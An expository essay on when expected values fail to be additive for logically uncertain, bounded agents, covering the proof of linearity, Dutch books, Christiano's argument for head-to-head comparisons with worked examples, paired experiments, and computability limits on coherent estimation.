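# Linearity of expectation under logical uncertainty: when E[X−Y] differs from E[X] − E[Y]

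## Expected value and uncertainty about logical facts

The expected value E[X] of an uncertain quantity X is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Decision theorists use it to rank options. Expected value is linear, meaning that E[aX + bY] = aE[X] + bE[Y] for any quantities X and Y and any fixed numbers a and b. Setting a = 1 and b = −1 gives E[X−Y] = E[X] − E[Y].

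Linearity of expectation is a theorem about probability distributions, and an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) may not have one. Someone who estimates the cost of each of two building plans, and then separately estimates the difference, can easily get a difference that does not match the first two estimates. The additivity gap is the size of this mismatch, E[X−Y] − (E[X] − E[Y]). It is zero for an agent that reasons from a single probability distribution, but it can be nonzero for an agent that has not worked out everything that follows from what it knows, as is the case for every real agent. Mathematicians and philosophers have proposed several accounts of expectation for such agents, which differ in which properties of ordinary expectation they keep.

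### The proof of linearity

The finite case is enough to see how linearity works. Halpern and Pucella, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, restrict themselves to it on the ground that most of the interesting issues already arise there. Start with a finite set of states, each a complete way things might be. Give each state s a weight p(s), with no weight negative and all of them summing to 1. A quantity X is a function that has some value X(s) in each state, and its expected value is

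E[X] = Σ p(s)·X(s), summed over all states s.

Suppose a street vendor must choose between selling umbrellas and selling ice cream tomorrow. X is the profit from umbrellas and Y the profit from ice cream.

| State | Weight | X | Y | X−Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Cloud | 0.3 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Sun | 0.5 | 10 | 80 | −70 |

Here E[X] = 20 + 12 + 5 = 37 and E[Y] = 0 + 6 + 40 = 46, so ice cream is ahead by 9. Averaging the last column directly gives 20 + 6 − 35 = −9, the same answer. The proof that this always happens takes three lines:

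1. E[X−Y] = Σ p(s)·(X−Y)(s), by the definition of expected value.
2. This equals Σ p(s)·(X(s) − Y(s)), because in every state the difference is the one value minus the other.
3. Multiplying out and splitting the sum gives Σ p(s)·X(s) − Σ p(s)·Y(s), which is E[X] − E[Y].

The proof does not require X and Y to be independent. The vendor's two profits are about as dependent as they could be, since weather that is bad for one is good for the other, yet E[X−Y] still equals E[X] − E[Y] exactly. Independence would guarantee that E[XY] equals E[X]·E[Y], but the vendor's profits are not independent, and E[XY] is 640 while E[X]·E[Y] is 1,702. So if someone's estimate of X−Y differs from their estimate of X minus their estimate of Y, an overlooked correlation cannot be the explanation, provided that all three estimates are expected values under one distribution.

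The proof uses two assumptions so natural that textbooks rarely discuss them. The first, common weights, is that the same p(s) multiplies X, Y and X−Y. The second, statewise subtraction, is that in every state the value of X−Y is the value of X minus the value of Y. Halpern and Pucella build statewise subtraction into their definition of a combination of two quantities. A bounded agent that evaluates X, Y and X−Y as three separate problems can violate either assumption.

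It is easier to use different weights by mistake than the table suggests, because people seldom list states. They are more likely to ask how probable each *value* is, and to use a second formula that Halpern and Pucella also give, E[X] = Σ x·p(X = x), summed over the possible values x. The two formulas agree when their probabilities come from the same distribution. But an agent that uses the second formula for X, Y and X−Y needs a separate list of probabilities for each, and must derive all three lists from the same distribution to keep the weights common.

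### Uncertainty about what follows

What is the 10^100th digit of pi after the decimal point? The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) with nearly this question, and supposes that most readers will give each of the ten digits a probability of about one tenth. The digit is far beyond the record computation, which reached 314 trillion (3.14 × 10^14) digits after 110 days on one server, according to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits* (March 2026). Nor can anyone derive the one tenth from a theorem. Mathematicians suspect that every digit appears equally often in the long run, as Eurasia Review's *Pi* noted in December 2026, but they have not proved it. As Yuan points out, the digit is not random, because the definition of pi determines it.

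The one tenth expresses logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts or definitions one already has. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from ordinary uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, in which case they have to look at the coin. The observer may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and they have not done the calculation. They can resolve this second uncertainty by thought alone.

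Many practical questions are of this second sort. A program that can read another program's code may have to decide whether to cooperate with it before it can prove how the other will act. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats this as a case of logical uncertainty and considers how an agent should assign "something like probabilities" to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. Number theorists use rules of thumb for this. In Yuan's example, nobody has yet tested a large number N for divisors, and a reasonable guess at the probability that it is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number.

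A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident an agent is in a statement. Credences need not obey the laws of probability, and under logical uncertainty they generally do not. Garrabrant and colleagues give a short argument for why. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then "1+1=2" implies φ, in the logician's sense that the first cannot hold while the second fails. Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. So φ is at least as probable as 1+1=2, and its probability is 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that φ has probability 0, so a credence of one tenth in φ violates the laws of probability in either case.

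An agent that keeps its credence of one tenth and also follows the laws of probability has a worse problem. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on a discussion site, describes an agent that gives a credence of one half each to a far digit being odd and to its being even. One of those statements is false, and a false statement of arithmetic implies anything, including that the agent is about to win a fortune. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so the agent should be at least half confident that it will win the fortune.

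Probability theory therefore idealises the agent as logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The statistician Leonard Savage saw that this was awkward even as an ideal, because someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi could comply with the theory only by computing the digit, which might cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking took up Savage's problem in 1967 and called it entirely general, which seems right. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an example. Mathematicians were fairly confident of it for generations before it was proved. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the AI model Claude in November 2026. A logically omniscient agent would have been certain of it all along, but it seems perverse to call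 everyone else irrational for having been uncertain for 167 years.

### Coherence and Dutch books

Credences are coherent when they all agree with a single probability distribution over logically possible states. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses essentially this definition as a standard for the confidence that language models report. Yuan gives an equivalent form for mathematical statements: a logical truth has credence 1, equivalent statements have equal credence, and the credence in A is the credence in "A and B" plus the credence in "A and not B". Coherence in this sense allows doubt only about statements that the axioms of arithmetic do not decide, so it rules out doubt about the digits of pi.

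The classic argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, concerns betting. Suppose an agent's credence in a statement is the price, in dollars, at which it will buy a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent with credence 0.51 in both a statement and its negation. A bookie sells the agent both bets for $1.02. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses two cents whatever happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable on its own, that together guarantee a loss. When credences in incompatible statements add up to too little, the bookie takes the other side of the same bets.

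The argument is less convincing against a logically uncertain agent. Suppose the statement is that the 10^100th digit of pi is odd, and the agent moves to credences of 0.5 in it and 0.5 in its negation. The two-cent trick no longer works. But if the digit is in fact even, a bet on "odd" pays nothing in any logically possible state, so an agent that buys that one bet for 50 cents is sure to lose its money and, by the strict definition, has already fallen to a Dutch book. A bookie needs to understand only the word "not" to exploit credences of 0.51 and 0.51, but would have to know the digit to exploit 0.5 and 0.5 reliably.

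I think most people's intuition is that the first agent has made a mistake and the second has not.

 

Yuan thinks immunity to every Dutch book is far too much to require of a reasoner that is not logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against betting strategies that a computer can work out efficiently.

### Three properties that pin down expected value

Linearity is one of three properties that together amount to having a probability distribution. Halpern and Pucella state the result, which they describe as well known, for any rule E that assigns a number to each quantity on a set of states. The rule is the expectation of some probability distribution, and of only one, exactly when

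- it is linear: E[aX + bY] = aE[X] + bE[Y];
- it is monotone: if X is not above Y in any state, E[X] is not above E[Y];
- it gives constants their own value: if X equals c in every state, E[X] = c.

To prove that these properties are enough, we recover the distribution from E. For any set of states U, we define the probability of U as the expected value of the quantity that is 1 in the states of U and 0 elsewhere. The set of all states has probability 1, because its quantity is the constant 1. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, by monotonicity. If U and V do not overlap, the quantity for their union is the sum of their quantities, so their probabilities add by linearity. Any quantity on finitely many states is a weighted sum of these 0-or-1 quantities, so linearity also fixes its expected value, which agrees with the usual formula.

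It follows that no probability distribution can produce the estimates of an agent with a nonzero additivity gap, however sensible each estimate looks alone. The converse is false, because logical uncertainty alone does not produce a gap. An agent that gives credence one tenth to each possible value of the far digit of pi will estimate the digit at 4.5. But the digit is the same whole number in every logically possible state, so it is a constant, and the constants property requires the estimate to equal that number. The agent violates this property, yet its estimates may still be additive. It can even satisfy all three properties if it counts the ten candidate digits as ten states, nine of them impossible.

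Proposals for agents that are not logically omniscient can be compared by which of the three properties they weaken, and the vendor's table illustrates each case. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9, give a rule that is linear and monotone but values a guaranteed 100 at 90. Weights of 0.7, 0.7 and −0.4, which sum to 1, give a rule that is linear and preserves constants but values a ticket that pays 1 in sunshine and nothing otherwise at −0.4, less than no ticket. Valuing every quantity at its worst case, as a cautious vendor might, is monotone and preserves constants but is not linear. This rule, an extreme instance of what Halpern and Pucella call a lower expectation, values umbrellas at 10 and ice cream at 0, a difference of 10, but values umbrellas minus ice cream at −70.

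## Why comparing two options directly can beat estimating each

The street vendor used separate estimation to choose between umbrellas and ice cream, working out the expected profit of each and comparing the two. In direct comparison, an agent instead estimates the difference between two options without first estimating either one. If the agent reasons from a single probability distribution, both methods give the same answer because E[X−Y] = E[X] − E[Y].

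In *Estimates vs. Head to head comparisons* (2013), the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that comparing two options directly is often more accurate in practice than estimating each one separately. He was criticising a view he had held himself, that someone who keeps track of the uncertainty in their estimates loses nothing by estimating every option and picking the highest. Christiano published the essay on his blog, Rational Altruist, and then reposted it on LessWrong, where readers argued about whether separate estimation could cause a fully rational agent any problem.

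### Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob have a year to choose between two interventions, X and Y, both of which do good by reducing carbon emissions. Alice will estimate the value of X, Bob will estimate the value of Y, and they will carry out whichever looks better. Alice estimates the reduction from X (A1) and the good done by each unit of reduction (A2), then reports A1 × A2. Bob does the same for Y and reports B1 × B2. Neither is biased, and each trusts the other completely.

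A2 and B2 estimate the same quantity, since a unit of carbon does the same harm whichever project prevents it. X is therefore better than Y exactly when X reduces emissions by more. Errors in A2 and B2 can change which project Alice and Bob choose, even though they don't affect which one is better.

Christiano gives no figures, so suppose that X reduces emissions by 10 units and Y by 9, and that Alice and Bob both estimate these reductions correctly. Each unit is actually worth 5, so X is worth 50 and Y is worth 45. Alice and Bob each estimate what a unit is worth, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 30%, or 1.5. If Alice's estimate is 4 and Bob's is 6, Alice values X at 40, Bob values Y at 54, and they choose Y.

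Alice's report has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 × 1.5 = 15. Bob's has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 13.5. The gap between the reports therefore has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(15² + 13.5²), or about 20.2. The gap is normally distributed and its mean is 5/20.2 ≈ 0.25 standard deviations above zero, so it is positive about 60% of the time. After a year's work, Alice and Bob therefore choose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The intervention they choose is worth 48.0 on average, compared with 47.5 for a coin toss and 50 for always choosing X.

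Now suppose they agree on a single estimate W of the worth of a unit, with the same 30% error. The estimated difference is 10W − 9W = W. They choose correctly unless W is negative, which requires an error of more than 3.3 standard deviations, so they are right over 99.9% of the time. Even with an error of 100%, they would choose correctly 84% of the time. They could also choose correctly without estimating W, because 10 units are worth more than 9.

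Direct comparison removes only the errors that the two options share. If Alice's and Bob's estimates of the *reductions* also had independent errors of 10%, comparing those estimates directly would pick the better intervention about 77% of the time.

### Variance and covariance

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, makes the general rule easy to state. Write X̂ and Ŷ for the estimates of X and Y. Then

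Var[X̂ − Ŷ] = Var[X̂] + Var[Ŷ] − 2 Cov[X̂, Ŷ].

The covariance in the last term is the average product of the two estimates' deviations from their means. It is positive when the estimates tend to be too high together and too low together. When Alice and Bob work apart, it is zero, and the variance of the difference is 225 + 182.25 = 407.25. When they share W, the covariance is 10 × 9 × 2.25 = 202.5, and the variance of the difference falls to 407.25 − 405 = 2.25, even though the estimates of X and Y are each as uncertain as before.

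In between, the estimates of worth might be correlated without being identical.

| Correlation between A2 and B2 | Standard deviation of the estimated difference | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 1.5 | over 99.9% |

Most of the benefit comes when the two estimates have nearly identical errors, which almost cancel in the comparison. When the true difference is small compared with the errors, errors that are only similar do not cancel enough to help much.

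People who compare systems by simulation have long used this formula. Suppose a bank wants to know how much a second cashier would shorten its queue. It could simulate a thousand days with one cashier and a different thousand days with two, but some of the difference would arise because one set of days happened to be busier. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, analyse the usual remedy, which is to feed both simulations the same stream of random numbers so that both have the same customers. This lets the person running the simulation control the covariance in the formula, while the systems determine the two variances.

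Sharing the random numbers does not always help. Glasserman and Yao emphasise that the two systems should respond to their inputs in the same direction. If a larger random number never lowers either system's output, the covariance cannot be negative. The vendor's two products respond to the weather in opposite directions, and the covariance of their profits is −1,062. The difference in profit has a variance of 4,489 per day if the vendor simulates both products on the same days, but 2,365 if it simulates them on separate days. The vendor would need nearly twice as many simulated days to reach the same accuracy with shared weather.

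In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader compared the argument to paired statistical tests. A well-known example comes from a trial in Scottish schools in which 10,000 children received milk every day for four months and another 10,000 served as controls. The statistician William Sealy Gosset reviewed the trial in *The Lanarkshire Milk Experiment*, under his pen name Student (1931). According to Elderton (1933), he suggested that the experimenters should have used identical twins, giving milk to one of each pair. *The Power of Twins* explains that twins share their genes and their home, so they differ much less than two random children do, and an experiment on twins needs fewer children to detect the same effect. Since twins are scarce, Karl Pearson proposed going back to the record cards and pairing children who had started with the same height and weight.

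The milk trial also shows how an apparently shared error can fail to cancel. The experimenters weighed the children in their clothes, first in February and then in June, so lighter summer clothing would understate every child's weight gain. The error would have cancelled if both groups had shed the same weight of clothing. But Elderton thought that the children given milk were probably a little poorer than the controls and so had less winter clothing to shed, which would make milk look better than it was.

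### Could Alice and Bob have avoided the problem?

Alice and Bob could read each other's reports, notice that A2 and B2 measure the same thing, and replace them with one figure. Christiano agrees that this fixes the example but doubts that it fixes much else, because two estimates rarely have an intermediate quantity exactly in common. For example, in a choice between a health programme and an education programme in a poor country, the natural calculations might not share a single step, yet both depend on how society there works and on what happens in the long run. If the two calculations are wrong about those things in related ways, some correction would take advantage of the relationship. But that correction could be complicated, and Alice and Bob would have others to make after it. Christiano concludes that in general it is not clear how to fix the problem without being logically omniscient.

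Christiano suspects this but does not prove it. He does show that good calibration is not enough to make separate estimation the best method. (An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things it considers 70% likely turn out to be true.) Alice and Bob are perfectly calibrated and still choose badly. To prove that separate estimation is best, one would also have to assume that their beliefs use all the available information, including whatever they could learn from every other way of making the estimate. A logically omniscient agent would satisfy this assumption, but Alice and Bob needed only the fact that a unit of carbon is worth the same in both projects. How much a real agent can gain by looking for facts like this is a practical question, and Christiano knew of no literature on it.

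Christiano argues that even one person's estimates can be inconsistent, so having the same person make both would not reliably fix the problem. When he estimates the same thing several times without remembering his earlier answers, he tends to get different results, and when he estimates A and B separately, the two estimates rarely add up to his estimate of A+B.

A commenter pointed him to an experiment on this. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight general knowledge questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States (then 30.3%). They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at every question. One group of 255 people gave second guesses immediately, and another 173 people gave them three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with psychology students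 in *Measuring the crowd within again*. The table shows the mean squared error of the guesses, so lower is better. Steegen and colleagues computed the figures for the original experiment from its raw data.

| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 0.70 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 0.55 |
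| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 0.80 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 0.69 |

In all four groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. If people repeated the same errors, averaging would not improve accuracy, so part of the error must change from one guess to the next.

The last column, which neither paper reports, measures how similar the errors of the two guesses are. If e1 and e2 are those errors, the error of the average guess is (e1 + e2)/2. Its mean squared error is a quarter of MSE1 + MSE2 + 2C, where C is the mean of e1 × e2. In the first row, C = (4 × 508 − 555 − 638)/2 = 419.5. Dividing C by √(555 × 638) gives 0.70. The result would be 1 if everyone made exactly the same errors twice, and 0 if the two sets of errors were unrelated.

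If Alice estimated the worth of carbon twice, once for each project, with errors correlated between 0.55 and 0.80, she would choose the better project between 64% and 71% of the time, a modest improvement on the 60% that she and Bob managed together. This comparison is rough and probably a little unfair to her, because the experimenters required the second guess to differ from the first, while someone making a careful estimate can write down the first answer and use it again. It is also unclear how much forgetting matters. Vul and Pashler found that averaging the two guesses improved on the first by more when the second came three weeks later than when it came immediately, but Steegen and colleagues found almost no difference, an improvement of 50 against 48.

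The replication is itself a good example of a paired test. In the immediate group, averaging lowered the squared error of the first guess by 48, which is small compared with the variation between people. The standard deviations were 336 for the first guess and 313 for the average. If Steegen and colleagues had taken the first guesses from one group and the averages from another of the same size, the improvement would have been about 2.3 times its standard error (the typical size of a sampling error). But people who did well on one measure also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93, so comparing each person with themselves made the improvement 8.7 times its standard error with the same data.

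### How much cancels in realistic cases

Christiano says partial cancellation is common, though the example, in which carbon cancels perfectly, may look contrived. Someone comparing two health programmes, X and Y, can set aside how much health matters, since that affects both, and ask how many more people X reaches and how much more it does for each person. If X reaches 1.5 times as many people as Y and does 0.8 times as much for each, it is 1.2 times as good, and no one has to estimate the total health gained from either programme. Christiano suggests concentrating on the comparisons that matter most and treating the options as equal on the rest, which might lower the total error.

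In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (2022), the statistician Jonas Moss describes a way to value research by comparison. Specialists judge how much more valuable one piece of work is than another, which is a more concrete question than what either is worth. Moss then uses their answers to estimate the value of each piece.

One commenter on *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* objected that two ways of reducing emissions will usually also differ in cost. The money saved by choosing the cheaper one could do good elsewhere, so Alice and Bob do need to know what carbon is worth. This is correct, and it weakens the case for direct comparison but doesn't overturn it. Suppose X costs more than Y, and the extra money could do 3 units of good elsewhere. X is still better by 2 units. With a shared estimate, Alice and Bob now choose X whenever W is above 3, which happens 91% of the time,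 compared with 54% when they use separate estimates.

Long lists of options are a more serious difficulty. Twenty options require 20 separate estimates, but there are 190 pairs to compare. Another commenter wrote a short program to show that if the difference is estimated afresh for each pair, the estimates for A − B and B − C need not sum to the estimate for A − C.

Christiano also uses the example to reconsider advice he had often dismissed, that people should ignore an estimate if its error bars are too big. The standard Bayesian response is to give a noisy estimate little weight, but not zero. Christiano gave this response himself when a commenter suggested dropping the noisiest terms from a sum. He recommended moving each noisy measurement towards the value you expected beforehand, and then including it.

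This only partly solves Alice and Bob's problem. Suppose that before doing any research they both expected a unit of carbon to be worth about 5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Their prior expectation is then as reliable as their research, so each should report a figure halfway between 5 and their own research estimate. This halves the noise in both reports, and they choose the better project 69% of the time. But if they both discarded their research on the worth of carbon and used 5, they would compare 50 with 45 and choose correctly every time. Any other positive number would work too, as long as they both used it. Discarding the research would make their estimates of what each project is worth less accurate, but it is the best way for them to find out which project is better.

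### Whether the example conflicts with the theorem

In the comments, Christiano claimed that the example disproves the attractive conjecture that, in a fair environment, a sufficiently rational agent should put a value on every option and pick the highest. A reader replied that the conjecture might fail for humans but not for sufficiently rational agents, and pointed out the theorem that E(X−Y) is positive if and only if E(X) is greater than E(Y).

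The theorem follows from linearity, since a difference is positive exactly when the first number is larger. The earlier example, in which Alice thinks a unit of carbon is worth 4 and Bob thinks it is worth 6, doesn't contradict the theorem. To see this, we can have each of them value *both* projects.

| Estimate of a unit's worth | Value of X | Value of Y | X−Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's, 4 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
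| Bob's, 6 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| The average, 5 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Linearity holds in every row, and Alice and Bob would each choose X. They end up with Y only because they compare Alice's figure for X with Bob's figure for Y, which comes from a different row.

Alice reports E[X | Alice's evidence] and Bob reports E[Y | Bob's evidence], where the bar means "given". Linearity relates expected values that are given the *same* evidence, because its proof requires common weights and different evidence produces different weights. Two people can start from one probability distribution, follow the laws of probability perfectly, and still end up in Alice and Bob's position because they learn different things. If Alice and Bob pool their evidence, as in the last row, separate estimation works. So the example shows that comparing estimates based on different information is unreliable, but it does not refute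 linearity for an agent with a single state of information.

Christiano answered that the theorem depends on which consistency conditions one may impose on the agent. It holds for probability distributions, but no computable agent has beliefs that satisfy every obvious consistency condition, because such an agent would have to give probability 1 to every provable statement. He added that this is not just a result of human irrationality. He suggested that one could perhaps find a set of conditions that a computable agent can satisfy and show that maximising expected value is best under those, though he did not think it would be straightforward.

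He is right that no computer program can meet all the conditions, so the reader cannot assume that a sufficiently rational agent has a probability distribution. The two of them are largely disagreeing about what "sufficiently rational" means. But this does not imply that a computable agent must violate linearity, since an agent can satisfy any one of the conditions without satisfying them all. Linearity is especially easy to satisfy for a single pair of options, because the agent can estimate X and Y separately and define its estimate of X−Y as the difference.

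Doing this would not help Alice and Bob. From reports of 40 and 54, they would estimate X−Y at −14, which makes the additivity gap zero, but they would still choose the wrong project. Suppose they keep the two reports but also compare the projects directly, using the average worth of 5, and estimate X−Y at 5. The additivity gap is then 5 − (−14) = 19. Their estimates contradict each other, but they choose correctly if they go by the comparison. An agent that removes its additivity gap by discarding its best estimate becomes consistent but less accurate.

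Christiano takes a similar view elsewhere in the thread, asking why it should matter whether his beliefs have particular consistency properties if they are his best available guess. The commenter he was answering reasonably worried that people who call any feeling of confidence a probability can go badly wrong. For example, someone who gives a credence of 1% to each of a thousand far-fetched, mutually exclusive scenarios has credences that add up to 10. If they noticed that the total could not exceed 1, they would take each scenario much less seriously. Checking for consistency is valuable when it exposes such an error, even for someone who will never be fully consistent.

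A single program can end up in Alice and Bob's position without any new evidence from the outside world. Suppose the worth of a unit of carbon is defined as the average output of a fixed climate model over a million listed scenarios, and the program has time to run only a hundred of them for each project. The program has the model and the list, so its uncertainty is entirely logical. If it runs one hundred scenarios while evaluating X and a different hundred while evaluating Y, it will get two different figures for the worth of carbon. It can pool all two hundred results if it detects that both calculations involve the same quantity. When the connection between two calculations is less obvious, finding it also takes computing time.

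## Where the proof of linearity fails for a bounded agent

The proof of linearity assumes that all three expectations use the same probability weights and that the value of X−Y in each state equals the value of X minus the value of Y in that state. A bounded agent, which has limited time and computing power, can violate either assumption without noticing.

### Different weights for different quantities

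Suppose that thinking about umbrellas reminds the street vendor of wet days. The vendor values umbrellas with weights of 0.3 for rain, 0.3 for cloud and 0.4 for sun, but returns to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to value ice cream and the difference between the two. Umbrellas are now worth 30 + 12 + 4 = 46, the same as ice cream, but the direct comparison still puts ice cream 9 ahead. The additivity gap is −9 − (46 − 46) = −9.

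If an agent uses weights p for X, q for Y and r for X−Y, the gap is

Σ (r(s) − p(s))·X(s) − Σ (r(s) − q(s))·Y(s), summed over all states s.

The vendor moved a tenth of the weight from sun to rain when valuing umbrellas. Umbrellas earn 90 more in rain than in sun, so the shift raised their expected earnings by a tenth of 90, which is 9.

Unlike Alice and Bob, whose evidence differed, the vendor has only one body of evidence and has weighed it differently for different questions.

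### States in which the subtraction is wrong

An agent can also use the same weights throughout but get the arithmetic wrong within the states. Let A be a hundred-digit number that the agent knows is prime. Let X be the number of primes among the 1,150 consecutive whole numbers starting at A, and let Y be the same count without A. The agent estimates that about 1 in 230 numbers of this size is prime, so it expects about five primes in each list. It considers two equally likely states, one where primes are sparse in this region and each list has 4, and one where they are dense and each list has 6. It then notices that the lists differ only by A, which is prime, so X−Y must be 1.

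| State | Weight | X | Y | X−Y, by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Dense | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The agent estimates X at 5, Y at 5 and X−Y at 1, so its additivity gap is 1. Both rows are impossible states, which the agent treats as possible although arithmetic rules them out.

To find the gap in general, let p(w) be the weight of state w, and let the agent record X(w), Y(w) and (X−Y)(w) as three separate entries. Then

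1. E[X−Y] − (E[X] − E[Y]) = Σ p(w)·(X−Y)(w) − Σ p(w)·X(w) + Σ p(w)·Y(w), by the definition of expected value.
2. The weights are the same in all three sums, so this equals Σ p(w)·[(X−Y)(w) − X(w) + Y(w)].

The expression in square brackets is the subtraction error in state w. It is zero in every logically possible state, so the whole gap comes from impossible ones. If those states have a total weight of 5% and the subtraction is never off by more than 10, the gap cannot exceed 0.5.

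An impossible state does not always produce a gap. For example, an agent unsure of a far digit of pi can still subtract correctly in every state it considers. Errors can also cancel. If the shortcut had given 1 in the sparse state and −1 in the dense state, the gap would have been zero, even though the agent would have been wrong in both.

The size of the gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong, since raising the estimate of X to 6 or lowering the estimate of Y to 4 would close it. Here the estimate of X is wrong, because the agent treated A as a number that might or might not be prime. Counting A as one certain prime and applying the rule of thumb to the other 1,149 numbers gives about 6 for X and 5 for Y.

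The three estimates also don't show which assumption the agent broke, because any case where it uses different weights can be rewritten as one where it includes impossible states. For the vendor, a combined state can consist of one weather for valuing umbrellas, one for valuing ice cream and one for valuing the difference. The combined state "rain, sun, sun" has weight 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, and in it X is 100, Y is 80 and X−Y is −70 instead of 20. Averaging over all 27 combined states with this single set of weights gives the same three estimates as before, 46, 46 and −9.

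### Expressions and the numbers they denote

Like Alice and Bob, the agent could close its gap by defining its estimate of "X−Y" as its estimate of "X" minus its estimate of "Y". This rule applies to written expressions, hence the quotation marks. Some designers of heuristic estimators, procedures that estimate mathematical quantities from arguments, require linearity in this form.

The prime-counting agent would then estimate "X−Y" at 5 − 5 = 0, and its additivity gap would be zero. But let Z be the number of primes in the list that contains only A. The agent knows that A is prime, so it estimates "Z" at 1. A one-line proof shows that Z equals X−Y, so the agent estimates the same number at 0 under one name and at 1 under the other.

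Ordinary expectation cannot assign different values to two expressions for the same quantity, because it applies to the quantity itself. If two quantities are equal in every logically possible state, monotonicity requires their expected values to be equal. So an agent that stipulates linearity over expressions, but estimates equal quantities differently, loses monotonicity. To be linear over the numbers themselves, it would also have to give the same estimate to any two expressions that denote the same number.

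### Why the conflict cannot be removed in general

That would require the agent to recognise when two expressions are equal. A program can list the theorems of arithmetic one after another, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is a theorem. An agent waiting for a proof that two expressions are equal may therefore wait forever.

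No computable estimation procedure avoids this. Suppose an agent's procedure always finishes and returns an estimate for any expression. Let D be a program that runs this procedure on the expression "the output of D", then outputs 0 if the estimate is above one half and 1 otherwise. (A standard construction allows a program to refer to its own code.) Because the procedure always finishes, D does too, so anyone can prove what D outputs by running it. Yet the agent's estimate of that output is wrong by at least one half.

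The difference between D's output and d is provably zero. If the agent estimates this difference as zero and the constant d as d, it has an additivity gap of at least one half. If it stipulates linearity instead, its estimate of the difference must be at least one half away from zero. More computing power lets the agent handle any particular D, but there is a new D for the improved agent.

The agent might limit itself to a language in which a program can answer every question, such as propositional logic, which combines basic statements using "and", "or" and "not". The program can check all 2^n ways of making n basic statements true or false. But 100 statements give about 10^30 ways, too many for a bounded agent to check.

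Checking credences for coherence in this language means deciding whether some probability distribution over the 2^n cases matches all the credences. Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) points out that, by de Finetti's theorem on Dutch books, the problem is equivalent to checking coherence in the betting sense. Credences are expected values of 0-or-1 quantities, so checking estimates in general is at least as hard.

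*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short argument that checking whether credences are coherent is NP-complete. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs, because any coherent set of n credences fits a distribution that gives weight to at most n + 1 cases. It is at least as hard as any problem in NP because setting every credence to 1 turns it into the question of whether all the statements can be true together, which was the first problem shown to be NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case.

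*On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* reports that the problem remains NP-hard even when every statement has the form "A or B", where A and B are each a basic statement or its negation. Without probabilities, a computer can solve this restricted case quickly.

A small example suggests why probabilities make consistency harder to check. An agent has credence 0.4 in each of three statements and is certain that no two of them are both true. Any two of these credences are consistent, since they add up to 0.8, but all three add up to 1.2, which is more than the maximum of 1. An agent that checks its credences only in pairs will never find the mistake.

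### Coherence relative to what the agent knows

Savage suspected that any attempt to free his theory from logical omniscience would end in paradox, though he admitted he could not prove it. Hacking was more hopeful and proposed that a person must give credence 1 to a logical truth only if they know it is one. The same idea limits additivity, so that a person's credence in "A or B" must equal the sum of their credences in A and B only if they know that A and B are incompatible.

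On this approach, the states are the possibilities the agent cannot yet rule out, and an expected value is an ordinary weighted average over them. Linearity holds wherever the agent knows the relevant equation. The prime-counting agent knows that 4 − 4 is not 1, so its estimates are at fault. An agent that had not noticed that the two lists differ only by A could estimate X and Y at 5 each and Z at 1 without being irrational. Under Hacking's standard, therefore, one additivity gap can be irrational and another of the same size not, depending on what the agent knows.

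In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber objected that defining coherence relative to what the agent knows preserves too little of the mathematics of probability and relies on knowledge, a philosophically difficult notion. Garber wanted to keep coherence and change the states instead.

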